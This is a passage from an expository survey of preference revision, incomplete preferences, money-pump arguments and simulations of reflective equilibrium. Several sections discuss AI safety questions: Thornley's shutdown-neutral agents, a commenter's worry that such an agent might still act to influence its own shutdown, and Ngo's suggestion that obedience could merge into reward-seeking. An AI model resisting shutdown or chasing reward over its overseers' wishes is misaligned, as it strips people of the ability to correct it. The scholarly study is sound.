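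Liberatore also considers changing natural revision so that an input that fits everything resets the ranking to a complete tie. The changed rule could turn any ranking into any other by forgetting everything and then learning again. But Liberatore finds the exception artificial and leaves open whether a better-justified rule could do the same.

Two other proposals bring ties back without a special exception. The first adds numbers to the ranking. Spohn, in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, rejected both the lexicographic rule and the natural one, partly because an agent can't undo a revision made by either. When a level empties, the remaining levels close up and leave no record of where it was. The film user's ranking b > a > c could have come from a > b = c, a > b > c or a = b > c, and the ranking alone doesn't show which.

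Spohn therefore assigns numbers to items and strengths to inputs, as Jin and Thielscher's rule does. If two films both stand at 0 and the user comes to prefer the first with strength 1, the second moves to 1. Withdrawing the preference means accepting it again with strength 0, which brings both back to 0. Using numbers can even create a new tie, as it did for Sam's salad and chicken soup in the section on postulates.

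Konieczny and Pino Pérez object that often nobody supplies the strength, and an arbitrary one is hard to justify. Their own proposal keeps the plain ranking but doesn't require an input to be accepted immediately. Each time an input arrives, every item that doesn't fit it drops one level relative to those that do. If an item that fits is one level below an item that doesn't, the first arrival makes them tie, and the fitting item moves ahead only if the input comes again.

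Suppose the film user ranks a > b > c. Hearing "b is best" once gives a = b > c, and then hearing "c is best" once gives a = b = c, a complete tie. Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that rules of this kind can reach any ranking from any other. The theorem about complete ties doesn't apply here because the rule lacks the first property, since the user has no favourite after hearing "c is best". So ties are lost when a rule accepts every input at once and never merges levels, not simply because its changes are small.

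### Preferences with gaps

All these results assume that the agent can compare every pair of options. Chomicki and Song, in *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision*, allow pairs that the agent can't compare. They count an option as best if the agent prefers no available option to it, so several options can be best without being tied.

In their example, a database user looking for a car prefers newer cars within each make and has no preference between cars of different makes. The cars in stock are a 2002 VW, a 1997 VW and a 1997 Kia. The 2002 VW beats the older VW, but nothing beats the Kia, so the 2002 VW and the Kia are both best. The user didn't want the Kia and adds a preference for a VW over any other make of the same year. The 1997 VW now beats the Kia, and by transitivity so does the 2002 VW, which is the only best car left.

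If each revision keeps all the old comparisons and only adds new ones, the set of best options can only shrink. An option leaves the set when the agent comes to prefer something else to it, and that preference is permanent. The set can't become empty if there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycle. It therefore changes at most n − 1 times for n options, and the agent never needs to reconsider options it has ruled out.

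The condition is strict, because adding comparisons can create a conflict. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and c to d, and then adds preferences for b over c and d over a. Neither new comparison directly contradicts an old one, but the four together form a cycle. To remove the cycle, the agent has to drop or reverse a comparison, and the guarantee no longer applies.

When new preferences override old ones, the set of best options can grow. Suppose someone prefers the arthouse film to both the biopic and the comedy and can't compare those two. If she reverses both preferences, she goes from one best film to two. *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* also considers a method that gives neither the old nor the new preferences priority. If the old preference is "a over b" and the new one is "b over a", they cancel, leaving neither option preferred to the other, so both can be best.

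Withdrawing preferences has a similar effect. Mindolin and Chomicki describe Mary, who wants the newest car and, among cars of the same year, the cheapest. The best car is a 2007 Kia at 12,000. She decides that this is too narrow, and that a 2007 VW at 15,000 isn't worse. To keep the rest transitive, she also gives up her preference for the Kia over 2007 cars priced in between, and she ends up with two best cars.

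Gaps therefore close steadily only if the agent never takes back a comparison. The theorem doesn't explain why an agent would keep adding comparisons, and the argument that trading would push it to add them needs separate support.

### Two losses, neither of them a single goal

Under the splitting rules an agent loses ties, and under full meet it loses levels. The house buyers from the first section, who judge a house good or bad on cost, quality and neighbourhood, illustrate how each loss affects the number of criteria. A buyer begins with all eight kinds of house tied, then comes to want a good neighbourhood, then good quality, then low cost.

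| After wanting | Lexicographic: levels | Full meet: houses on top | Full meet: houses tied below |
|---|---|---|---|
| good neighbourhood | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| good quality | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| low cost | 8 | 1 | 7 |

Under lexicographic revision, the buyer ends up with exactly Alice's ranking, which has no ties and takes three criteria to explain. The ties disappeared because the buyer considered more criteria. Chomicki and Song describe the same process in users who find their ranking too coarse because it ignores some feature of the options, and then use that feature to separate options that had been tied.

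Full meet leaves only two levels, but describing the favourite still takes three criteria, because the top house is the one that is good in all three respects. The buyer no longer has any preference among the other seven, and is indifferent even between a house with one fault and a house with three.

Either pattern can also occur when only one criterion counts. The buyer in the first section who considers only cost has two levels, and would have no ties if all the prices differed. Someone's values would narrow to one goal only if the inputs themselves kept favouring the same criterion, and the theorems don't determine the inputs.

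The splitting rules, though, can make an agent more decided but never less. When two options are tied, a consideration that the agent has so far ignored could settle the choice without overriding any preference. Someone who is indifferent between two cheap flats can choose the one with the better view. Once an earlier input has put one flat ahead, the view can change the choice only by reversing a preference.

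## Arguments that repairs drift toward one dominant goal, and the replies

In the last section, an agent's preference gaps closed steadily only if it kept adding comparisons and never took one back. There are two informal arguments that an agent would keep adding them. The first is that an agent with gaps does worse when it trades, so it will fill them in. The second is that agents prefer simple values, so they will merge many narrow ones into a few broad ones. Writers mostly make these arguments about AI systems, but much of the reasoning applies to any agent that can change its own preferences.

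### What a gap can cost

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) compares a Fabergé egg with a long-lost wedding album. Suppose someone can't say which she would rather have, even if a dollar is added to either one. Call the egg plus a dollar A, the egg alone A-, and the album B. She prefers A to A-, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

An agent starts with A. A dealer offers her B for it, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer A to B. The dealer then offers to swap her B for A-, which is A minus a dollar, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer B to A-. Her preferences permitted each swap, but the two together leave her a dollar worse off.

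The egg owner can be trapped because she has a gap between A and B. If they had been tied, B would have been better than A-, and she would have refused the second swap. This trap is weaker than the one that caught the stamp collector in the first section. The stamp collector wanted every swap she made, but the egg owner could have refused either offer without going against any preference. Thornley calls such a trap non-forcing and credits the example to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

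Thornley disputes a popular argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, meaning that they will give every outcome a score and pick the option with the highest average score. The argument claims that certain theorems show that an agent that doesn't do this will sometimes do worse than it could by its own standards, and that advanced AI systems won't keep doing worse than they could. Thornley went through the theorems that people usually cite and found none that proves the claim about agents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that preferences have no gaps, as does the complete class theorem, which comes closest to what the argument needs.

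An agent can avoid the remaining problem, the dealer's trick, by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The egg owner turned down A when she took the album, so under this rule she must refuse A-. Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and plans ahead. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X. Both options would be worse than X, so the agent wouldn't have turned X down.

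One might object that an owner who always refuses A- for the album simply prefers the album to A-, so she has closed that gap. But she refuses only because she once gave up A. If she had inherited the album and never owned A, she could either keep it or swap it for A-. Johan Gustafsson argues that it is irrational for a preference to depend on the past in this way. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, answers that an agent's designer need only ask whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it plainly can.

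### The case for closing gaps by contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, start from a different agent, which keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer. This agent never swaps A for B, so the dealer can't fool it, but the agent can miss gains. Their example is a pair, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David ranks anchovy above both, and John ranks it below both. The pair therefore has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two, just as the egg owner has a gap between the album and each version of the egg. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, though, they can sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. If David would lose too much anchovy this way, they can let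 a random draw decide whether one of the concessions takes effect.

Suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 7/9, decided by a single random draw at the start.

| Topping | David's score | John's score | Chance without contract | Chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
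| cheese | 0 | 0 | 1/125 | 1/125 |
| mushroom | 1 | 2 | 13/125 | 7/125 |
| anchovy | 3 | 1 | 21/125 | 21/125 |
| pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 29/125 | 35/125 |
| sausage | 4 | 4 | 61/125 | 61/125 |

The chance of anchovy is unchanged, while some of the chance of mushroom has moved to pepperoni. This raises each one's average score from 3.02 to 3.07, so both should sign.

The general argument has four premises:

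1. The agent prefers A to A- and has a gap between B and each of them.
2. It can bind its later choices before any offers arrive.
3. By binding them at random with suitable odds, it can keep B as likely as before and make A likelier at the expense of A-.
4. It will take any commitment that improves its prospects by its existing preferences.

The agent therefore keeps committing itself until no such trio of options is left. Any two options it still doesn't rank must then compare the same way with every third option, so the missing preference works like a tie, and a single score can represent the whole ranking.

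This process settles, but where it settles depends on chance. In two draws out of nine, David keeps his veto, and pepperoni and anchovy end up tied. Otherwise pepperoni ends up above anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell don't establish which ranking an agent with many such trios would reach.

The ranking still reflects two people's tastes rather than serving one dominant goal, just as the complete ranking of Alice, the house buyer from the first section, reflects three criteria. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, suggests that working out what goals an advanced AI would develop can matter more than formally modeling its decision procedure.

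Wentworth had defended the opposite view four years earlier. The new argument has several caveats. John and David plan ahead when they sign but not when they trade. This makes sense if a designer, or evolution, sets an agent's preferences in advance, but it is odd in a single mind. If they did plan ahead while trading, they might value a mushroom pizza for what they could later swap it for, and that value would change as time ran out. They might also expect different offers, and then there may be no odds that suit them both.

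### Petersen's rule and the worry about trammelling

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that the missed gains come from how Wentworth and Lorell's agent chooses, not from the gaps in its preferences. That agent looks one step ahead and keeps what it has by default. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, rules out any that is worse than another available plan, and follows any of the rest. Later, if its preferences allow several ways to continue, it avoids any that are worse than something it could have had earlier.

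If the egg owner starts with A- and the dealer offers B for A- and then A for B, an agent that keeps what it has refuses the album and never gets the dollar. Petersen's agent sees that it could end with A-, B or A. It rules out A- because it prefers A, accepts the album, and then either keeps it or swaps it for A. When it starts with A and the dealer makes the original offers, it also ends with A or B. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends with one outcome when it could have reached another that it prefers. A version of the result also holds when outcomes depend on chance.

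But such a rule might gradually make the agent act as if it had no gaps, a worry that Petersen calls trammelling. Once the egg owner has swapped A for the album, she will always refuse A-. In a part written with Eric Chen, Petersen denies that her gap has closed. At the outset she could have ended up with A or B, and she had no preference between them. A- was never acceptable, because A was available. They compare her with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

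In a comment on the article, Wentworth replied that this only moves all the trammelling to the start. After choosing a plan, the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The pizza example supports Wentworth. The plan with concessions gives both John and David a higher average score than the plan without concessions, so Petersen's rule excludes the second plan, and the pair will trade much as if they had signed a contract.

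Petersen replies by looking at more than one choice. Offered A, A- and B, the egg owner takes A or B. A ranking without gaps can allow for both only if A and B are tied. If she is then offered A, B and B+, where B+ is the album with a dollar, she may still take A, but someone for whom A and B were tied would always take B+. No ranking with ties fits both choices, so she still has the gap.

Another commenter raised a case in which the agent chooses between A- and B, knowing that it can later swap B for A. It has a preference gap between A- and B, but must take B, since otherwise it would end with A-. Petersen points out that it can still finish with either A or B. The commenter was concerned about the step itself, because an AI system that has no preference about being shut down might still take steps that affect whether anyone shuts it down. An agent can have gaps between final outcomes without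 being neutral about every step toward them.

### When the rule does close gaps

Trammelling in Petersen's own sense, where repeated choice shrinks the set of acceptable options, requires unforeseen new options. Petersen proves that an unforeseen decision leaves all the acceptable options open if it involves only options that were known at the start. Suppose the egg owner has the album, and a series of dealers unexpectedly offer her an egg plus money, in different amounts but never more than $10. She refuses each time.

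| Egg offered for the album | Does the rule allow the swap? | Least money an egg must come with from then on |
|---|---|---|
| egg and $5 | yes | $5 |
| egg and $4 | no | $5 |
| egg and $8 | yes | $8 |
| egg and $5 | no | $8 |
| egg and $10 | yes | $10 |

Under the rule, she could at first swap for the egg and $5 but later could not, although her preferences never changed. Her refusals raised the minimum she could accept with the egg, and below it she acts as if she preferred the album. Had she accepted the egg and $8, she would have set a minimum for albums instead. So what she may choose depends on the order of the offers.

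The minimum can't rise above the best egg, because she can't have turned down anything better. The same is true of the best album. More generally, suppose that options fall into groups, and that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Petersen proves that, however many decisions the agent faces, it stays free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. The proof doesn't cover chance events.

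Human gaps rarely have this shape. In Thornley's example, someone can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips to the mint doesn't settle it, but adding raisins would make pistachio the better choice. Thornley calls a gap local if a large enough change closes it. With local gaps, the groups in Petersen's theorem no longer exist. The egg owner would take the album and a million dollars over the plain egg or the plain album, so she can compare it with both, but she can't compare those two with each other. By a weaker result of Petersen's, she can still choose freely among options that have gaps between them, as long as there is nothing she prefers to any of them.

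### Gaps that cost someone else

Thornley proposes giving AI agents permanent gaps in their preferences. An agent would have preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but none between courses of different lengths, however good or bad they are. It wouldn't give anything up to delay shutdown. Thornley argues that because the agent can stick to a plan, the threat of trades that leave it worse off gives it no reason to fill the gaps.

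Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the gaps still lead agents to forgo gains. Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines to collect coins in small grid games. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two moves, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent tends to press it, because a longer game lets it collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length ends up with the short game about as often as the long one. It collects as many coins as possible in whatever time it has, but doesn't try to get more time. The more coins the longer game offers, the more the neutral agent leaves behind, with no limit.

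This agent has lost nothing by its own preferences, since it doesn't prefer the longer game, but its choice leaves whoever wanted the coins with fewer of them. The people who train and use the agent may therefore decide to train the gap away, and Thornley's rule and Petersen's theorems don't address this pressure. The pressure is weaker for local gaps, because a large enough gain closes them, which limits how much the agent can pass up.

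### Does minimal repair supply the trading pressure?

An agent that only repairs conflicts between its preferences has no reason to add a missing comparison. Suppose it prefers A to A- and compares B with neither. These preferences contain no cycle, so there is nothing to repair. If a bad trade makes the agent want to change something, Thornley's rule solves the problem without changing any comparison.

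If the agent changes its preferences anyway, one new comparison is enough to stop the dealer. If it now prefers B to A-, it refuses the dealer's second offer, and if it now prefers A to B, it refuses the first. These repairs are equally small but lead to different preferences, so here too the choice between them is arbitrary. Each leaves one pair uncompared, which the agent can treat as a tie.

New options can reopen the problem, though. Suppose the agent adds "B over A-" and then comes across an egg with two dollars, which it prefers to A but can't compare with B. It still can't compare A with B either, so another bad trade can lead it to add another comparison. An agent that always reacts this way, and keeps meeting new options and bad trades, would add one comparison after another. The drift comes from the trades and from the agent's habit of responding with new preferences instead of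 remembering its past choices. Wentworth and Lorell's agent goes further and adds comparisons to gain something even when nobody has exploited it.

### The pull of simpler values

In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as Newton's mechanics became a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest moral example is utilitarianism, where someone begins with ordinary moral views and comes to care mainly about maximising welfare. If honesty was one of the original values, it is now only a means to welfare, and the person may start lying whenever that does some good.

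The drift toward one goal would begin when an agent acquires many narrow values, some of which conflict or give no answer in new cases. The agent would then adopt a broader value because it agrees with most of them and also covers the unclear cases. Any value that doesn't fit the broader one would now look disproportionately complicated, and the agent might drop it for simplicity.

Ngo's agent balances simplicity against conservatism, meaning preserving the values and goals it already has. Minimal repair is conservatism alone. Alice's ranking illustrates the effect of adding a preference for simplicity. Cost settles 16 of its 28 comparisons, quality 8 and neighbourhood 4. If she drops a criterion, the comparisons it settled become ties. Suppose each lost comparison carries a penalty of 1, and each criterion she keeps carries a complexity penalty of p.

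| Criteria she keeps | Comparisons lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| cost, quality, neighbourhood | 0 | 3p |
| cost, quality | 4 | 4 + 2p |
| cost | 12 | 12 + p |
| none | 28 | 28 |

Alice does best to keep all three criteria if p is below 4, to drop neighbourhood if p is between 4 and 8, and to care only about cost if p is between 8 and 16. Above 16, she does best to have no preferences at all. An agent making minimal repairs has a p of zero, so it never gives up a comparison for the sake of simplicity. If Alice has to reverse one comparison between two houses that are adjacent in her ranking, she reverses it and leaves the other 27 alone. The simulations in the next section also put an explicit weight on simplicity.

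Ngo doesn't expect the extreme outcome either, in which an AI wants only to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape, as some writers fear. Ngo argues that an AI that still had its earlier values would find that goal alien, and that one about as conservative as a human would hesitate to change so much. How simple a goal is for an agent also depends on the concepts it already uses to understand the world, so "maximise human flourishing" may be nearly as simple for it as a goal about molecules. People also systematise some of their values much less than others. They may systematise their morals, but they rarely feel the urge to systematise their taste in food.

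A commenter on Ngo's article asked why an agent would rewrite its values at all. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and a simpler value W supports all three, it can use W as a shortcut and still care about X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values may not be well defined. When two moral rules conflict, an agent with only those rules has no way to decide between them, but an agent with a broader value does. On this view, a capable mind will notice that part of its thinking doesn't make sense and correct it.

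Another commenter suggested the smaller correction of adding a special case in which one rule beats the other. This is close to a minimal repair, and it makes values more complicated. The commenter compared it to how chess experts' rules become finer and gain many exceptions. An agent that repaired its values this way for years would drift away from a single simple goal. But if it cared about simplicity or ran short of memory, it would also have more to gain from replacing the whole list of rules and exceptions with a broader value.

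Minimal repair can still let a value disappear, because it counts only comparisons. Suppose no two houses on sale in Alice's town match on both cost and quality. Neighbourhood then never decides between them, so she could drop that criterion without changing any choice she faces. Under a rule that counts only those choices, keeping it and dropping it are equally small changes, and even a slight preference for simplicity would favour dropping it. If she dropped it and later moved to a town where matching houses were common, she would be indifferent between one in a good neighbourhood and one in a bad neighbourhood. One of Ngo's commenters proposed a similar process for values that other values always outvote.

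Ngo acknowledges that the account is speculative, and it doesn't determine which broad value an agent would reach. In two of Ngo's examples for AI systems, obedience and human morality might merge into doing what people would have wanted in some ideal setting, and obedience and a wish to appear trustworthy might merge into getting high reward. An AI that started with all three values could end up with either goal, depending on which two it merged first.

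## Computer simulations of mutual adjustment between judgments and principles

In the last section, Alice the house buyer gave up criteria only if simplicity had some weight of its own. Some computer models of moral reasoning represent that weight as a number, so researchers can change it and see where thousands of simulated agents end up.

The models simulate reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their judgments about particular cases and their general principles to each other until the two fit. Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955 for rules of logic, and John Rawls later named it. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023) starts from Goodman's advice to change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we are unwilling to accept, and to reject a conclusion if it violates a rule we are unwilling to change. Philosophers who support principles with examples are usually using this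 method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

Goodman's advice doesn't settle what to do when someone is equally unwilling to give up the rule and the conclusion. Critics have therefore long doubted that the method leads to a single result. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, describes two versions of the objection. Peter Singer in 1974, and Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath in 2010, argued that people who start with different judgments will continue to disagree because the method is too conservative. Daniel Bonevac in 2004 and Tristram McPherson in 2015 argued that the result can also depend on the order of the adjustments, or on the choice between equally permissible ones. In the most extreme version of the objection, the method could justify almost anything.

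### A score for how well judgments and principles fit

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned reflective equilibrium into a model that a computer can run. The model represents a topic as a list of sentences and their negations, with a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. The agent has a set of judgments, called commitments, which need not cover every sentence, and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. Its judgments may be inconsistent given the arguments, but its theory must be consistent.

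Freivogel gives an example with four sentences about killing one person to save others:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

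Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. At the start, the agent accepts the first three and has no view on the fourth.

The score of a state is a weighted sum of three measures, and the weights add up to 1:

- Account = 1 − (x/n)², where n is the number of sentences, not counting negations. Here x is the total penalty for misfits between theory and judgments. A judgment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply costs 1, and an implication on which the agent has no view costs 0.3.
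- Systematicity = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², where k is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness = 1 − (y/n)², where y is the number of original judgments the agent has dropped or reversed.

The agent first picks the theory that scores highest with its current judgments, then the judgments that score highest with that theory, and keeps alternating until neither step changes anything. If several options tie for the best, it keeps its current one if that is among them, and otherwise chooses at random.

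Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The first step then comes down to two theories.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence 4 alone | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| sentences 1, 2 and 3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |

The agent adopts sentence 4 and then accepts everything that sentence implies, so it now thinks the bystander must not divert the trolley. This raises the score to 0.994, and the process stops.

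The single principle scores higher because it gains 0.25 in systematicity and loses only 0.1 in account. If the weights were 0.7 on account and 0.2 on systematicity, the agent would instead adopt its three judgments as principles and reject sentence 4. It would stop there with a score of 0.95, although the state based on sentence 4 would still score 0.994. Reaching that state would require changing its theory and its judgments at once, and the model allows it to change only one of them per step.

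Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because each change raises the score and there are only finitely many states. The count of unlocked pairs guarantees stopping in the small cases in the same way. The agent also measures faithfulness from its original judgments, whereas the film user measured each change from the latest ranking and could loop.

### Giving up a judgment that conflicts with nothing

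A preference cycle fits into Beisbart and colleagues' model, though they don't apply it to preferences. The sentences are "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", the negation of each is the reverse preference, and the arguments express transitivity. With Freivogel's weights, an agent that accepts all three preferences finds three theories tied for first place, each consisting of two of the preferences. The agent picks one theory at random and reverses the preference it leaves out. This is a minimal repair, and the random choice determines the final ranking.

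Minimal repair leaves consistent commitments alone, but the model can still change them. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, an agent accepts five sentences, a to e, which don't conflict. The principle P implies a, b and c and rules out d. The principle Q implies c, d and e and rules out b. The weights are 0.55 on systematicity, 0.35 on account and 0.10 on faithfulness. By symmetry, the agent is equally likely to end up with either principle.

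| Sentence | At the start | Ending with P | Ending with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | accepted | accepted | no view |
| b | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| c | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| d | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| e | accepted | no view | accepted |

An agent making minimal repairs would have kept all five judgments. In this model, keeping them requires five principles and gives a score of about 0.82, compared with about 0.99 for either endpoint in the table.

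An agent that ends up with Q first adopts Q and a as its two principles and rejects b. Then it drops a from the theory, because a second principle now worsens the score slightly more than leaving one judgment unexplained. Finally it drops the judgment a, though nothing it believed contradicted a, and this improves the score by only about 0.001. Ngo's account of value systematization predicts this kind of loss for values that don't fit a broader one.

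### How often agents end in the same place

Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. Each topic had two random sets of starting judgments, for a total of 26,000 setups. Freivogel counted only full equilibria, in which the agent has the highest score available from its starting point and its theory implies all its judgments and nothing else.

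In 13,621 setups the agent could reach at least one full equilibrium, and in 10,440 of those (77 per cent) it could reach only one. In 2,444 topics, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those topics (27 per cent) both led to the same one.

Freivogel excludes the other 12,379 setups because an endpoint that falls short of the ideal isn't a fair test of the method. Those setups matter more for the question of where repeated repairs settle, because their agents also reached endpoints.

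Each agent also compares every possible theory at one step and every possible set of judgments at the next. It never makes a series of small changes whose order could matter, so, as Freivogel notes, ties are the only source of path dependence in this model. The 77 per cent figure therefore measures how often ties make no difference. It is not evidence against the objection that the order of adjustments affects the result.

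Agreement short of an identical outcome was more common. Two agents are compatible if someone could accept all the judgments of both without contradiction. Among 7,368 pairs, 7 per cent were compatible at the start and 31 per cent at the end. Part of the rise comes from agents removing inconsistencies in their own judgments, because an agent with inconsistent judgments is incompatible with everyone and a full equilibrium is always consistent. Average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose less, from 0.46 to 0.57.

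Seventeen per cent of the pairs that were compatible at the start were incompatible at the end. Freivogel explains that the only theories covering both agents' judgments were sometimes too complicated to score well. In those cases, each agent chose a simpler theory, and the two theories contradicted each other.

To test the charge that anything goes, Freivogel took 30 topics and started the model from all 2,186 possible sets of judgments in each. About 870 starting points per topic led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different ones (both figures are medians). Some of this narrowing follows from the definition, because a full equilibrium must contain exactly what some theory implies, and many starting points don't. But in every topic, each sentence appeared in at least one endpoint and its negation in another.

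### The effect of the weight on simplicity

Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights. In the table, the typical number of endpoints is the median over the 30 topics.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Two starts, same endpoint | Compatible pairs, start to end | Typical number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% to 57% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% to 31% | 22 |
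| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% to 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% to 30% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% to 23% | 55 |

Freivogel concludes that systematicity promotes agreement because it limits the theories worth considering. The number of endpoints supports this, falling from 32 to 16 as the weight on systematicity rises across the three rows where faithfulness has a weight of 0.10. But the share of pairs that reach the same endpoint falls from 31 to 27 per cent and then rises to 34. The rows also start from different levels of agreement, because a different group of setups reaches full equilibrium under each weighting.

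The agreement may come with a loss of variety. Seven sentences and their negations allow only 14 theories with a single principle, so 16 endpoints is close to what one would see if nearly every agent adopted one principle. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) point out in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* that if faithfulness has no weight, the highest-scoring states are exactly the single principles, each combined with all its implications, whatever the agent's original judgments were.

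A single principle in this model may combine several goals, though. Beisbart and colleagues note that an agent can't merge two principles into one unless the list of sentences includes their combination. If a modeller added "honesty and fairness both matter" to the list, two principles could become one without any change in what the agent cares about. The same problem arose with the house buyers, since the number of criteria depends on what counts as one criterion.

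Whether the method is too conservative also depends on the weights. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two simple rules in 11,250 setups. One rule finds the smallest set of principles behind the agent's starting judgments and accepts whatever follows from those principles. The other, which is close to a minimal repair, keeps the judgments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random.

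With one set of weights, the model moved further from the starting point than the first rule did and removed more inconsistencies than the second. With another set, it did worse on both tests. Freivogel concludes that the method isn't too conservative if account and systematicity have enough weight. Distance from the start counts as a success in this study because critics had complained of too little change, but it would be a drawback for an agent that wants to change as little as possible.

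### Larger topics and smaller steps

Examples with seven sentences can disprove general claims. Freivogel's simulations show that the method doesn't always have a single outcome, and that it doesn't have as many outcomes as starting points. The simulations can't show how often real people would agree, because the arguments and the starting judgments were random. Freivogel also picked the main weights because they often led to full equilibria.

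Larger topics pose a further problem because an agent can accept a sentence, reject it or have no view, so each additional sentence triples the number of possible sets of judgments. Seven sentences allow 2,187 sets, counting the empty one, and the 25 sentences in Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of the trolley debate allow about 850 billion. No person could compare that many, so a realistic agent has to take smaller steps. Freivogel also expects larger topics to produce more ties, and so more endpoints.

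Freivogel and Cacean tested agents that change their view on at most one sentence at each step. They combined both kinds of search with two forms of the score: the original quadratic form, which penalizes each additional misfit more than the last, and a linear form, which penalizes every misfit equally. They ran 576,000 setups with six to nine sentences each and followed every possible route when options tied.

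The route and endpoint averages below use weights of 0.5 on account, 0.4 on systematicity and 0.1 on faithfulness, which are close to Freivogel's. The last column covers all the weights they tried.

| Score | Search | Routes per setup | Endpoints per setup | Endpoints with the highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quadratic | all options | 2 | 2 | 76% |
| quadratic | one sentence at a time | 19 | 4 | 33% |
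| linear | all options | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| linear | one sentence at a time | 19 | 1 | 45% |

With the quadratic score, small steps doubled the average number of endpoints, and the agents more often stopped short of the best state. With the linear score, about 19 routes usually led to the same endpoint. Many of these routes probably make the same changes in a different order, like the forks in the small cases that could be rejoined. Small steps therefore allow more routes, but whether the routes end in different places depends on how the agent adds up its misfits.

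A drawback of the linear score is that an agent using it can't compromise between account and faithfulness. Freivogel and Cacean prove that if account has more weight, the agent's final judgments always match its theory exactly. If faithfulness has more weight, the highest-scoring states never give up an original judgment.

Small steps also produced the clearest cases of collapse. When agents with the linear score changed one sentence at a time, 32 per cent of all routes ended with a single judgment, which was also the agent's only principle. These routes led to about 6 per cent of all endpoints. With the quadratic score, such collapses made up less than 1 per cent of routes and less than 1 per cent of endpoints. Freivogel and Cacean suspect that the cause is the measure of systematicity, which gives the maximum score to any single principle, even one that implies nothing else.

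In the *Summary* of their report, Freivogel and Cacean say that none of the four versions is best overall and that their results are not a solid basis for predictions about larger topics. The share of small-step agents that reach the best state already falls as topics grow from six sentences to nine.

### Judging one case at a time

In all these simulations, every sentence is available to the agent from the start. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) instead models agents who meet cases one by one, like someone who repairs conflicts as they arise. A case is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases may differ from it and still qualify. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

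If the principle and the intuition conflict, the agent can change the central case or the tolerance, ignore the intuition, or postpone the case. The agent never reconsiders a case it has classified, and any later change to its principle must be consistent with that classification. Every agent therefore settles. This rule works like the locks in the small cases, and it makes the result depend on which cases come first.

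A simplified example with four features shows how. A diner's principle is that a good lunch is hot, meat-free, cheap and small, and he allows one exception. When the principle clashes with an intuition, he prefers to change the central case. He will consider two lunches.

- The salad platter is cold, meat-free, cheap and large, and he feels that it is a good lunch.
- The meat soup is hot, contains meat, is cheap and small, and he has no feeling about it.

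If he considers the salad first, it differs from his ideal on two features. He changes his ideal to either a cold lunch or a large one, and accepts the salad. The soup differs from his new ideal on two features, so he rejects it. If he considers the soup first, it differs from his ideal on one feature, and he accepts it. The salad and the soup differ on three features, so no ideal lunch is within one feature of both. He therefore ignores his feeling about the salad and rejects it. He started with the same principle and feelings both times, so only the order of the lunches decided which one he accepted.

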